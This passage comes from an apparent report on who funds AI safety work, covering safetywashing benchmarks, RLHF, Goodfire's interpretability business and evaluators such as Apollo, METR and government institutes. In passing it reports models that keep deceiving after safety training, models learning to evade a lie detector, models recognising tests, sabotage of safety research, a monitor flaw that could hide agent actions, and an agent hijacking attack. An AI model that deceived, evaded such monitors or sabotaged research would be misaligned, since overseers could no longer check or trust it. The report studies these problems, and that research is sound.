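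The figures for individual topics are more persuasive. After an adjustment for shared authorship, universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for each one from a company. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation to companies' 8, but only 28 to companies' 24 on hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies. Inaccuracy annoys paying customers, so a developer that reduces it can expect to sell more, whereas most of the damage from misinformation falls on other people. The numbers are small and keyword searches miss papers, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies mainly fund work whose benefits they can keep.

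Spending would be better evidence than papers, and a little data on it has started to appear. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and 12 percent of the portion used for research and development driven by AI systems. But according to The Indian Express, the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. The computing figures cover one week at one company, which decides for itself what counts as safety, and they don't show which agendas it supports.

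### Safetywashing

That last problem is serious because many improvements make a model both safer and more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety, and tests how easily this could happen by checking whether generally more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single scale along which the scores varied most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Each model's position on that scale was its capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means that the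 two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resists "jailbreaks", prompts that people write to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
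| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so several of the supposed safety tests measured general ability as well as tests designed to measure it.

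Developers train more capable models anyway, because customers want them, and improvements like those in the top half of the table arrive with the new models. A donor therefore has little reason to fund those improvements. The properties in the bottom half need deliberate effort, because ordinary progress does not improve them and may make them worse. A company can still have a reason to make that effort. For example, developers want to avoid news reports that their chatbot helped to make a biological weapon, and refusing such requests loses them few sales.

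The results come from models that are now more than two years old, and a correlation between models can't show why the safety scores rose. The developers with the most computing power may also have put the most effort into safety training. A property can also improve with capability, but not fast enough. If a model's error rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, people may trust it with decisions where a single mistake would be unacceptable.

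Ren and colleagues attribute some safetywashing to companies' public relations and some to the habit of treating anything by a famous safety researcher as safety work. They add that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. Donors should therefore be suspicious of an agenda that passes the test too easily. If a safety team could find a commercial buyer tomorrow without changing its work, it may have been using charitable money to develop a product.

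### An agenda that companies absorbed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of a safety idea that people other than philanthropists have paid for. People choose the better answer from each pair a model produces. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to answers people prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores.

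Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017. They wanted to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula, and they tried the method on video games and simulated robots. The test would not have been encouraging then, because no company had a chatbot for the method to improve, and OpenAI was still a nonprofit that received $30 million from Open Philanthropy that year for general support.

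Large language models gave companies a reason to pay for RLHF. A model trained only to predict text often continues a request instead of carrying it out, and Delaney and colleagues describe how RLHF made models respond to what the user was asking for. It also made them less likely to insult people. Developers that used RLHF on their own models quickly got the benefit themselves, so companies no longer needed a donor to persuade them. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described RLHF as a very common method for language models.

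The history of the field compiled from 323 events also counts preprints on RLHF and closely related methods: 25 in 2021, 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025. That is a seventyfold increase, while the same compiler's count of all AI safety papers rose about elevenfold. The search terms are broad, and many of the later papers probably have nothing to do with safety. Those papers are themselves a sign of absorption, since RLHF became a normal part of building a chatbot and people with no interest in AI safety began to work on it.

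So a "no" today may not last. In 2017, the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable product, which can change within a few years. Time is much less likely to help an agenda whose findings no company would want to pay for.

### Whether it is still safety research

Ren and colleagues would reserve the term "safety research" for work that improves safety more than capability, which they call differential safety progress. Much of today's work on human preferences doesn't meet that standard, since scores on preference benchmarks mostly rise with capability. RLHF may even have increased some risks by making language models good enough to sell, which brought in the money to build more powerful ones.

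The standard is sensible for deciding what to fund, but it would be too strict for deciding whether training on human preferences counts as safety work. Developers also use this training to make models refuse dangerous requests, and the world would be less safe if they stopped. Car brakes are still a safety feature even though every manufacturer fits them, but a charity that wanted to reduce road deaths would not spend its money on fitting them to new cars.

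Donors should care more about the safety work that the companies leave undone. RLHF rewards answers that people like, and people sometimes like flattery or miss mistakes. This problem gets worse as models take on work that their human judges can't follow. It is also unclear how well RLHF works on a model that is deliberately hiding something. When Vox visited Anthropic in 2023, researchers there were trying to build a deceptive model that would stay deceptive after standard RLHF. The following year, they and their colleagues reported that models they had trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after safety training.

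Anthropic paid for that research, so companies sometimes fund the search for failures in their own methods. But they have less reason to fund this search than the methods themselves, and they can stop when the answers become expensive. So once an agenda succeeds commercially, the part that still needs a donor is probably the study of where it fails, preferably by people who don't work for the companies that sell it.

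## Interpretability

Interpretability looks like the agenda most likely to follow RLHF into everyday commercial use. The frontier developers have their own interpretability teams, and by February 2026 investors had put about $207 million into Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability tools and research. Goodfire's customers mostly want to fix a model or learn some science from it. Judging whether to trust a frontier developer's most powerful model requires different research, which probably still needs donors because it is much harder to find a buyer for.

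### Goodfire's investors

Goodfire began partly as a test of whether investors would pay for safety research. In December 2023, six months before he co-founded the company, Eric Ho argued on the forum LessWrong that for-profit safety organisations could grow faster than nonprofits and draw on a different pool of money, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors. Ho's co-founders were Dan Balsam, a colleague from his previous start-up, and Tom McGrath, who had helped to found DeepMind's interpretability team. They set up Goodfire as a public benefit corporation and raised money in three rounds:

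| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | not published |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | $200 million |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion |

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A, which Contrary Research describes as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a model's inner workings, "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt took part in Goodfire's larger round. Goodfire did not name Anthropic as an investor in that round, but the list in its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* ends with "and others".

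Most of these investors presumably want a return, so the rounds are better evidence of commercial promise than the shares that Coefficient Giving buys and gives away, but they are still bets on future sales. At an illustrative valuation of ten times annual revenue, Goodfire would need sales of $125 million a year to justify the Series B price.

Investors also seem to have put most of their money into one company. Of the rival interpretability start-ups that Contrary Research described in 2025, Tilde had raised $8 million and Wisent no more than £500,000. Replacing a single donor with private investment could therefore leave the agenda dependent on one start-up.

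### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire released its first product, Ember, in December 2024. It used sparse autoencoders, separate neural networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each ideally matching a concept. Customers could search for a feature, such as sarcasm, and turn it up or down in two of Meta's open-weight models.

Ember's list prices suggest a research tool more than a large business. Contrary Research reports a price of $1.90 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for the larger model, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer who used the larger model at that limit all year would have paid about $50,000.

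Silico, the newer product, is an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments. It costs $1,000 a month per user, which pays for roughly five to ten experiments a week. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with Balsam, reports that Goodfire is not making significant money on individual subscriptions. Goodfire also sends its own engineers to work with customers, and The Cognitive Revolution reports that these projects can easily cost seven figures. A $1 million project brings in as much as 83 Silico users do in a year, so large contracts probably matter more to the company's finances than subscriptions do.

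Goodfire gave no revenue figure in either funding announcement, and Contrary Research didn't have one either. Its named partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, the Japanese company Rakuten and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that builds AI models of DNA, but it is unclear how much each pays Goodfire. If Arc pays out of donations, some of Goodfire's revenue comes indirectly from philanthropy.

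Scientific customers want to learn what their models have discovered. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) lists Prima Mente among Goodfire's first customers. Prima Mente has a model that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, whose diagnostic value the scientific literature had not covered. Prima Mente can now investigate fragment length directly. A biotechnology company can keep much of the benefit from such a discovery, for example by developing a better test, so this customer passes the first question easily. However, its interests have less to do with AI safety than those of any other customer.

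Companies that train language models want fewer errors and lower costs. Goodfire claims in *Understand and debug your AI model* to have cut one model's hallucinations by 58 percent. It used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model was making something up. During further training, it rewarded the model for answers that the probe rated as sound. Goodfire says this cost about a ninetieth as much as having another language model judge the answers would have, with no loss on standard benchmarks. In other work, it used probes to detect when a model had settled on an answer but was still writing out its reasoning, and saved up to 68 percent of the tokens by stopping early. These are Goodfire's own figures, but results like these would give customers a clear reason to pay.

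Governments want assurance that a model is safe before companies or public services rely on it. Contrary Research suggests that Goodfire could help governments check whether AI systems comply with the law, and the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund, lists interpretability as a priority. But regulators have no particular reason to insist on evidence from inside the model, and if developers can satisfy them with ordinary tests, regulation creates demand for evaluations rather than interpretability.

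### What the frontier developers do themselves

Frontier developers seem to be the natural customers for a debugging tool. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Before its release, OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt "off", but they had no good way to trace that impression to a part of the model or to the training data that caused it.

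McGrath nevertheless thinks frontier developers are "terrible customers", as he wrote in a forum thread on *themanxloiner's shortform*. There are only a few of them and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worth making. A developer facing a bill that large would have a strong incentive to do the work itself, and its staff already have most of the skills. Goodfire would also have to reveal a lot about its method before anyone could build it into a training system, which would make it easy to cut Goodfire out.

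This is plausible because the developers already do so much interpretability research. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic aimed by 2027 to make interpretability reliable enough to detect most problems in a model. In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other teams tried to find it. In May 2026, it published a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 percent of real use.

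The Opus finding is awkward for Anthropic because a model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual. Anthropic published the finding anyway, so it can evidently tolerate some bad news about its own product. But the company chose what to look for and what to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the audit without access to the model.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after they did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In December, the team said it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and towards problems where it could measure progress. The field had struggled for a couple of years before this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how methods that had worked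 on tiny models failed on real ones, and how different teams that mapped the same model reported different results.

The turn towards measurable problems is probably a good way to manage research. Companies have an extra reason to like it, because measurable problems tend to be the ones that affect products. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that frontier developers now routinely use probes as guardrails. A developer that only needs a probe to catch dangerous requests has little reason to pay for a full account of how the model works.

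None of the developers publishes what it spends on interpretability, and Anthropic's figures for safety computing don't separate it from other safety work.

### An ambitious claim from a start-up

The more ambitious science has continued at Goodfire. On October 15, 2026, its researcher Nick Cammarata published an essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than most of the field believed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his reinterpretation of a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken the neuron as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy things, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

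He then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7 percent of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For the much larger Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is about 90 percent, although he counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

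Some OpenAI employees greeted the essay as a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi takes a position between these views and points out that the figures in the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpreting individual neurons could guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that detects pointed objects might play a quite different role when it fires together with another one.

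If Cammarata is right, interpretability will become cheaper, and a single company will find more of it worth paying for. The essay is also a public good funded by investors, because anyone can use its ideas, including Goodfire's competitors. Publishing such work can make sense for a young company that wants to attract good researchers and well-known customers. It will be harder to justify if the investors start asking for profits.

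### Is interpretability short of money?

The compiler of the 323-event history of the field reached a very different conclusion about interpretability's funding: that scientific attention to it runs about 37 times ahead of its grants. The calculation takes the average number of papers per dollar across the field, works out how many papers interpretability's grants should have produced at that rate, and compares this with the actual number:

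papers on interpretability ÷ (average papers per dollar × dollars for interpretability)

Interpretability had 36.9 times the average number of papers for its funding, but this is because the compiler counted only $1.04 million in grants for it. The searches found 657 preprints on the subject in 2025 alone. If the grants had paid only for those, each paper would have cost less than $1,600, which is less than a researcher's weekly salary at most of the organizations that produce them.

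Investors also fund interpretability. Adding Goodfire's $50 million Series A, which the compiler did not count as a grant, multiplies interpretability's funding by 49 and lowers the ratio of papers to money from 36.9 to about 0.75. A fair comparison with other agendas also requires adding the rest of the venture capital on the compiler's list to the field's total. The ratio is then near 1, which closes the gap between papers and money. The list also omits Goodfire's Series B, which would put money well ahead of papers.

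These corrected ratios are rough and don't measure need well. Start-ups spend part of their investment on sales and product engineering, and every version omits the frontier developers' spending. But the correction is large enough to show that the 37-fold gap mostly reflects who pays for interpretability. A donor who took the gap as proof of neglect could easily fund work that Anthropic or Goodfire would have done anyway. Interpretability researchers who don't work for a company may still be short of money, but the ratio can't show whether they are.

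### From understanding models to designing them

Goodfire had concentrated on explaining trained models, but in February 2026 it announced that it also wanted to shape what models learn during training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by McGrath, calls this "intentional design".

McGrath gives the example of training a model on text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both to do arithmetic and to talk like a pirate. Goodfire would use interpretability to work out which concepts each piece of text is about to strengthen, then let the model learn the arithmetic and block the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate part of the update doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn it, but McGrath says other algorithms can work. He imagines a language model eventually supervising the process, using written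 principles to decide what another model should learn.

Using interpretability to guide training would be valuable to anyone who trains models, and it might make the models safer. But many safety researchers want to use interpretability as an independent test, which this kind of training could undermine. Suppose a developer has a probe that detects deception and trains its model until the probe finds none. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way that the probe misses, and the developer can no longer use that probe to find out which.

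McGrath acknowledges the tension. He suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another, and he has some encouraging results. In the hallucination project, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model so that training could not change the internal activity the probe was reading. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. However, hallucination doesn't involve deliberate concealment, so this is only weak evidence about deceptive models.

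FAR.AI has studied the same problem, mainly with donors' money. In experiments published in 2025, researchers used a lie detector to help label the answers they trained language models on. Under one training method, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time. Models trained this way became honest when the detector was accurate enough or when the researchers limited how far training could change the model. Another method kept deception below 25 percent at realistic levels of accuracy. Knowing which method to use would help any one developer, but it would help all the others too. A company that sells training based on probes also has less reason than FAR.AI to look for cases where it fails.

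*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends Goodfire's interest in the subject on the grounds that Anthropic's fellows and FAR.AI have worked on it too, and that it would be a mistake not to find out whether it helps. One critic objected mainly to the prospect of Goodfire selling these methods to frontier developers, rather than to the research itself. The critic worried that those developers might then spoil the tools others need to check their models.

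McGrath said in themanxloiner's thread that he would endorse such methods in a frontier training run only after finding a strong solution to the testing problem. He thought it highly unlikely that the leading developers would become Goodfire's main customers, but he would not rule out selling to them, because he might want to offer monitoring tools or a training technique that had passed a high bar. His critic answered that a developer could buy the whole company. That seems the more serious risk, since an acquirer would not be bound by McGrath's personal standards, and an acquisition is a common way for investors to get their money back.

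Goodfire also has a commercial incentive to let customers use its tools in training, and nobody pays it to prevent that use. A probe that can improve a customer's product is worth more to the customer than one limited to testing, so Goodfire would give up some revenue by keeping a tool out of training.

### The questions without a buyer

Commercial customers only need interpretability to make a model work well enough. A developer that wants fewer hallucinations doesn't need Goodfire to find every mechanism that produces them. Ruling out a hidden plan requires a nearly complete account of the model, which Nanda doubts anyone can guarantee. Research on what would count as complete, or on why networks form the concepts they do, could take many years and might end in a proof that the goal is impossible. Goodfire says it will continue to do basic research, and I see no reason to doubt its researchers'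 sincerity, but basic research is the easiest part of its budget to cut.

Companies also have little commercial incentive to publish negative results. Ember relied on sparse autoencoders, so a study showing that they did worse than simple probes would not have helped its sales. Google DeepMind published such results, and Balsam now speaks frankly about Ember's faults. He told The Cognitive Revolution that turning a feature up too far produced gibberish because it pushed the model into internal states it never normally enters. By then, Goodfire had a newer product to sell. One participant in themanxloiner's thread also complained that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath replied that its standard paperwork no longer includes them. Such agreements matter more at a safety company than at most others, because former employees may be the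 only people who know that a method doesn't work.

Methods that might show a product to be unsafe are the hardest to sell. A developer may want the findings for its own use, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, but it has little reason to pay an outsider to publish them, and only the developer can grant access to a private model.

Nonprofits can take on some of this work. Transluce, a nonprofit with Schmidt Sciences among its early donors, assembled WeirdChat, a public dataset of strange answers that language models reliably give. In one case, a person who has had four drinks asks whether to drive home, given that everyone else has had eight, and the models say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to one neuron that tracked the number of drinks but responded too weakly, and corrected the answer by strengthening the neuron's response. Eric Schmidt's fortune contributed both to the donations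 that funded Transluce's discovery of the fault and to the investment that funded Goodfire's explanation of it.

A good reply, suggested by Ho's original argument, is that tools built for sale can also serve safety. Goodfire has built software for studying models with a trillion parameters, which few nonprofits could afford to develop. In a one-day internal hackathon, its staff used Silico to make guardrails against cyberattacks and classifiers that detect biological risks in protein models. The company also plans grants and discounts for safety researchers. Even at full price, a year of Silico costs $12,000, far less than a researcher's salary, so a donor could pay for the researcher while investors cover most of the cost of the tools.

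That would be good for research on open-weight models, although Goodfire would still control some decisions. Silico's agent runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Goodfire adds its own guardrails. Balsam sees no harm in letting users remove the safeguards from a small open model, but he treats a multi-trillion-parameter agent as a different class of risk. This policy is reasonable for a company, but it could block a legitimate study of how a very large model behaves without its safeguards. A researcher who wants to examine a frontier developer's private model has a more basic problem, because a Silico subscription doesn't include the model's weights.

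## Evaluations, audits and security testing

Evaluations have more kinds of potential buyers than any other AI safety work. Developers want to know whether a new model will break into someone's network, their business customers want to know whether they can trust an AI agent with their files, and governments want to know what a hostile user could do with the model. Investors have backed companies that hope to sell to all three groups. But an evaluation is only useful to outsiders if they can believe it, and almost everyone who might pay for one either prefers a particular result or controls what the evaluator can see.

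### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It launched in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, some starter funding and an estimated $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget. Its early donors included Open Philanthropy, according to Luthien, a start-up that later took a similar path. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, was Apollo's fiscal sponsor, so Apollo could receive donations without setting up its own charity.

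Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet it as a nonprofit. It also thought that safety research had to grow much larger to match the risks, and that making frontier AI safe would be a large market that it could help shape. This is plausible, but a company raising its first investment has an incentive to predict a large market. The venture firm 50Y led the round, whose size Apollo did not disclose. Macroscopic, which is also a donor, took part, so the round is weaker evidence of commercial promise than Goodfire's.

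When Apollo became a public benefit corporation (PBC), the new company bought intellectual property that donors had paid the nonprofit to develop. Apollo says it had told foundations that it might become a PBC, and had discussed the possibility in public since 2023. It hired an outside firm to value the property, and the company paid the nonprofit that price. The nonprofit will spend what it has left on its original mission, for example on the science of scheming. How well the donors were treated depends mostly on the price, which the announcement omits.

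Apollo Research tests models for frontier developers, and its list of past assessments in *Scheming research* includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It now also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents and blocks unwanted actions, such as leaking a password. Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* claims that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month for start-ups and multinational companies, but does not name them. Watcher has more obvious buyers than the evaluations do, because a company that stops its own agents from leaking secrets keeps nearly all of the benefit. Apollo still expects philanthropy to support its governance work and some of its research.

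To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board has three seats for now, so the other two directors can outvote him.

Apollo Research's rules on individual contracts probably matter more. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result and takes no grants or investment from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating that developer. Apollo also sometimes withholds its opinion, as in February 2026, when it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. However, its homepage carries warm endorsements from OpenAI's chief scientist and an OpenAI co-founder, which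 would be unusual on an accountant's website.

### Four months inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. The terms below come mainly from thezvi's account, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

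| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
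| Goodfire | Training runs, using its interpretability tools | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. Its team can see relevant code, training data and records of the rewards models received, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting.

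OpenAI can withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish a claim made in an interview, such as an engineer saying that her team ignored a warning, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

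The reported terms cover access and publication in detail but include no price. OpenAI is probably paying, because Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. Six people working for four months amounts to two person-years, which would cost about $1 million at an illustrative $500,000 per researcher per year, including overheads. That is trivial for OpenAI but could be important for Apollo, so Apollo would have more to lose if the relationship ended.

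Critics have focused on access rather than money. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said, "Nobody has access to internal Slack." Reading Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work, would help assessors discover what they had failed to ask about. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

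Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, but the article's comparison with Altman's pledge is fair. Unlike employees, who can learn things from unplanned conversations, these assessors mostly have to know in advance what they are looking for.

Even narrow access can reveal serious problems. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards,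 though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so the disclosure terms were worse for the public than Apollo's.

Goodfire's engagement with OpenAI looks more like consultancy than an audit, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve their models. One critic feared that a frontier developer might buy Goodfire. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

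### METR refuses the fee

METR takes the opposite approach to Apollo's. It says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company, so OpenAI presumably paid it nothing for either engagement. METR received its first institutional-scale funding in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED. The project raised about $38 million for METR's joint work with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*.

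METR's named supporters also include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Astralis Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Coefficient Giving is not named, but the list ends with "many others". The list also includes SFF, whose main round Moskovitz partly financed in 2026, so some of his money may reach METR indirectly. Although METR depends on philanthropy, it seems to depend much less on the main funder than Epoch AI or Redwood does.

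METR has tightened its funding rules as the conflicts have grown. In an earlier appeal for donations, it was open to gifts from individual employees of frontier developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all gifts from these employees, including gifts they direct through someone else. This could cost METR a lot of money, because Anthropic's employees may soon be among the largest new donors in the field. METR also competes with the developers for staff, and it complained in the appeal that their rising salaries made recruitment harder.

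METR does accept large numbers of free tokens from AI companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. These could count as company funding in kind. A developer that disliked a report could stop supplying them, although METR could presumably buy ordinary access instead if its donors covered the bill. It could not buy access to an unreleased model or its training records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it had wanted a broad survey of misalignment. Refusing the fee therefore protects METR from losing income over an unwelcome finding, but does not give it the power to insist on more access.

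METR also has two public sources of income. UK AISI appears among its supporters, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of an AI system. These sources suggest that governments will buy this expertise from a nonprofit that the developers don't pay, though they would not replace METR's donations.

### Start-ups that sell oversight and security

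Luthien, which works on oversight of coding agents, converted from a nonprofit to a PBC for more immediate reasons than Apollo's. It had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies, and was still waiting for the American tax authorities to approve it for tax-deductible donations. It also found grant decisions too slow for the coding-agent market. These reasons have little to do with whether customers will pay, and a faster grantmaker could have removed the last one. Slow grantmaking may therefore explain some of the movement from charity to company as much as investor interest does.

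Luthien's safeguards are also weaker than Apollo's so far. Its charter provides for a director elected by an outside "Mission Guardian", but the company has postponed the appointment and set no deadline. The founders hold shares with seven times the normal voting rights, which protects the mission from investors for as long as the founders remain committed to it.

Security testing has attracted more money. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they withstand them. In September 2025, it announced $80 million in investment led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI had already listed Pattern Labs, along with METR and Apollo, as an independent tester of its models. Irregular meets nearly every part of this report's test for attracting non-philanthropic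 funding. A developer whose model attacks someone else's network faces lawsuits, embarrassment and angry customers within weeks, and much of what Irregular learns helps developers build more secure products.

The market has very few buyers and few sellers, so one supplier's mistake can spread quickly. A headline in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* identifies Irregular as the source of misconfigurations that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular was hired to test whether models could break into other people's systems, and it may have helped them do so. This also weakens the case for relying on investors alone, because investment lets a testing company grow fast but doesn't make anyone check its tests.

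### Government testers

Governments mostly pay for evaluation by employing the evaluators themselves. UK AISI is the largest such employer, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI, although CAISI can also draw on its parent standards agency. The EU's AI Office buys more of its expertise from outside. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million in total over several years, covering six subjects, including loss of control.

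Those sums are large enough to sustain the agenda but would do little for most of the organisations that now pursue it. If the main funder left, a good evaluator at a nonprofit might find a job at UK AISI, but the nonprofit could not get UK AISI to pay its wage bill. Much less money reaches outside organisations through contracts. Even if one nonprofit won all nine million euros, it would receive far less than Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood.

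A government can pay for tests that a developer would not commission. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI used four models as research assistants inside a simulated frontier developer and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. It also tested whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use. A developer would want to know the results but would have less reason to want an official body to publish them.

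Developers can also get useful security work from governments. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two vulnerabilities that at first looked harmless because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack succeeded about half of the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) rightly presents this as a successful partnership. The testing may also have saved OpenAI from buying the same work elsewhere, so government testing could slightly shrink the private market.

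The drawback of government funding is political rather than commercial. A ministry that hopes an AI company will open its next office in the country has reason to avoid criticizing it. Access is also a problem, because these testing agreements are voluntary. Before the release of GPT-5.5, UK AISI reported a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but UK AISI, despite its public funding, was unable to verify the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

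### Buyers created by laws and pledges

In 2020, OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development* summarised a report that called for a task force on ways of "conducting and funding" independent audits. Legislators have since begun to make developers pay for them.

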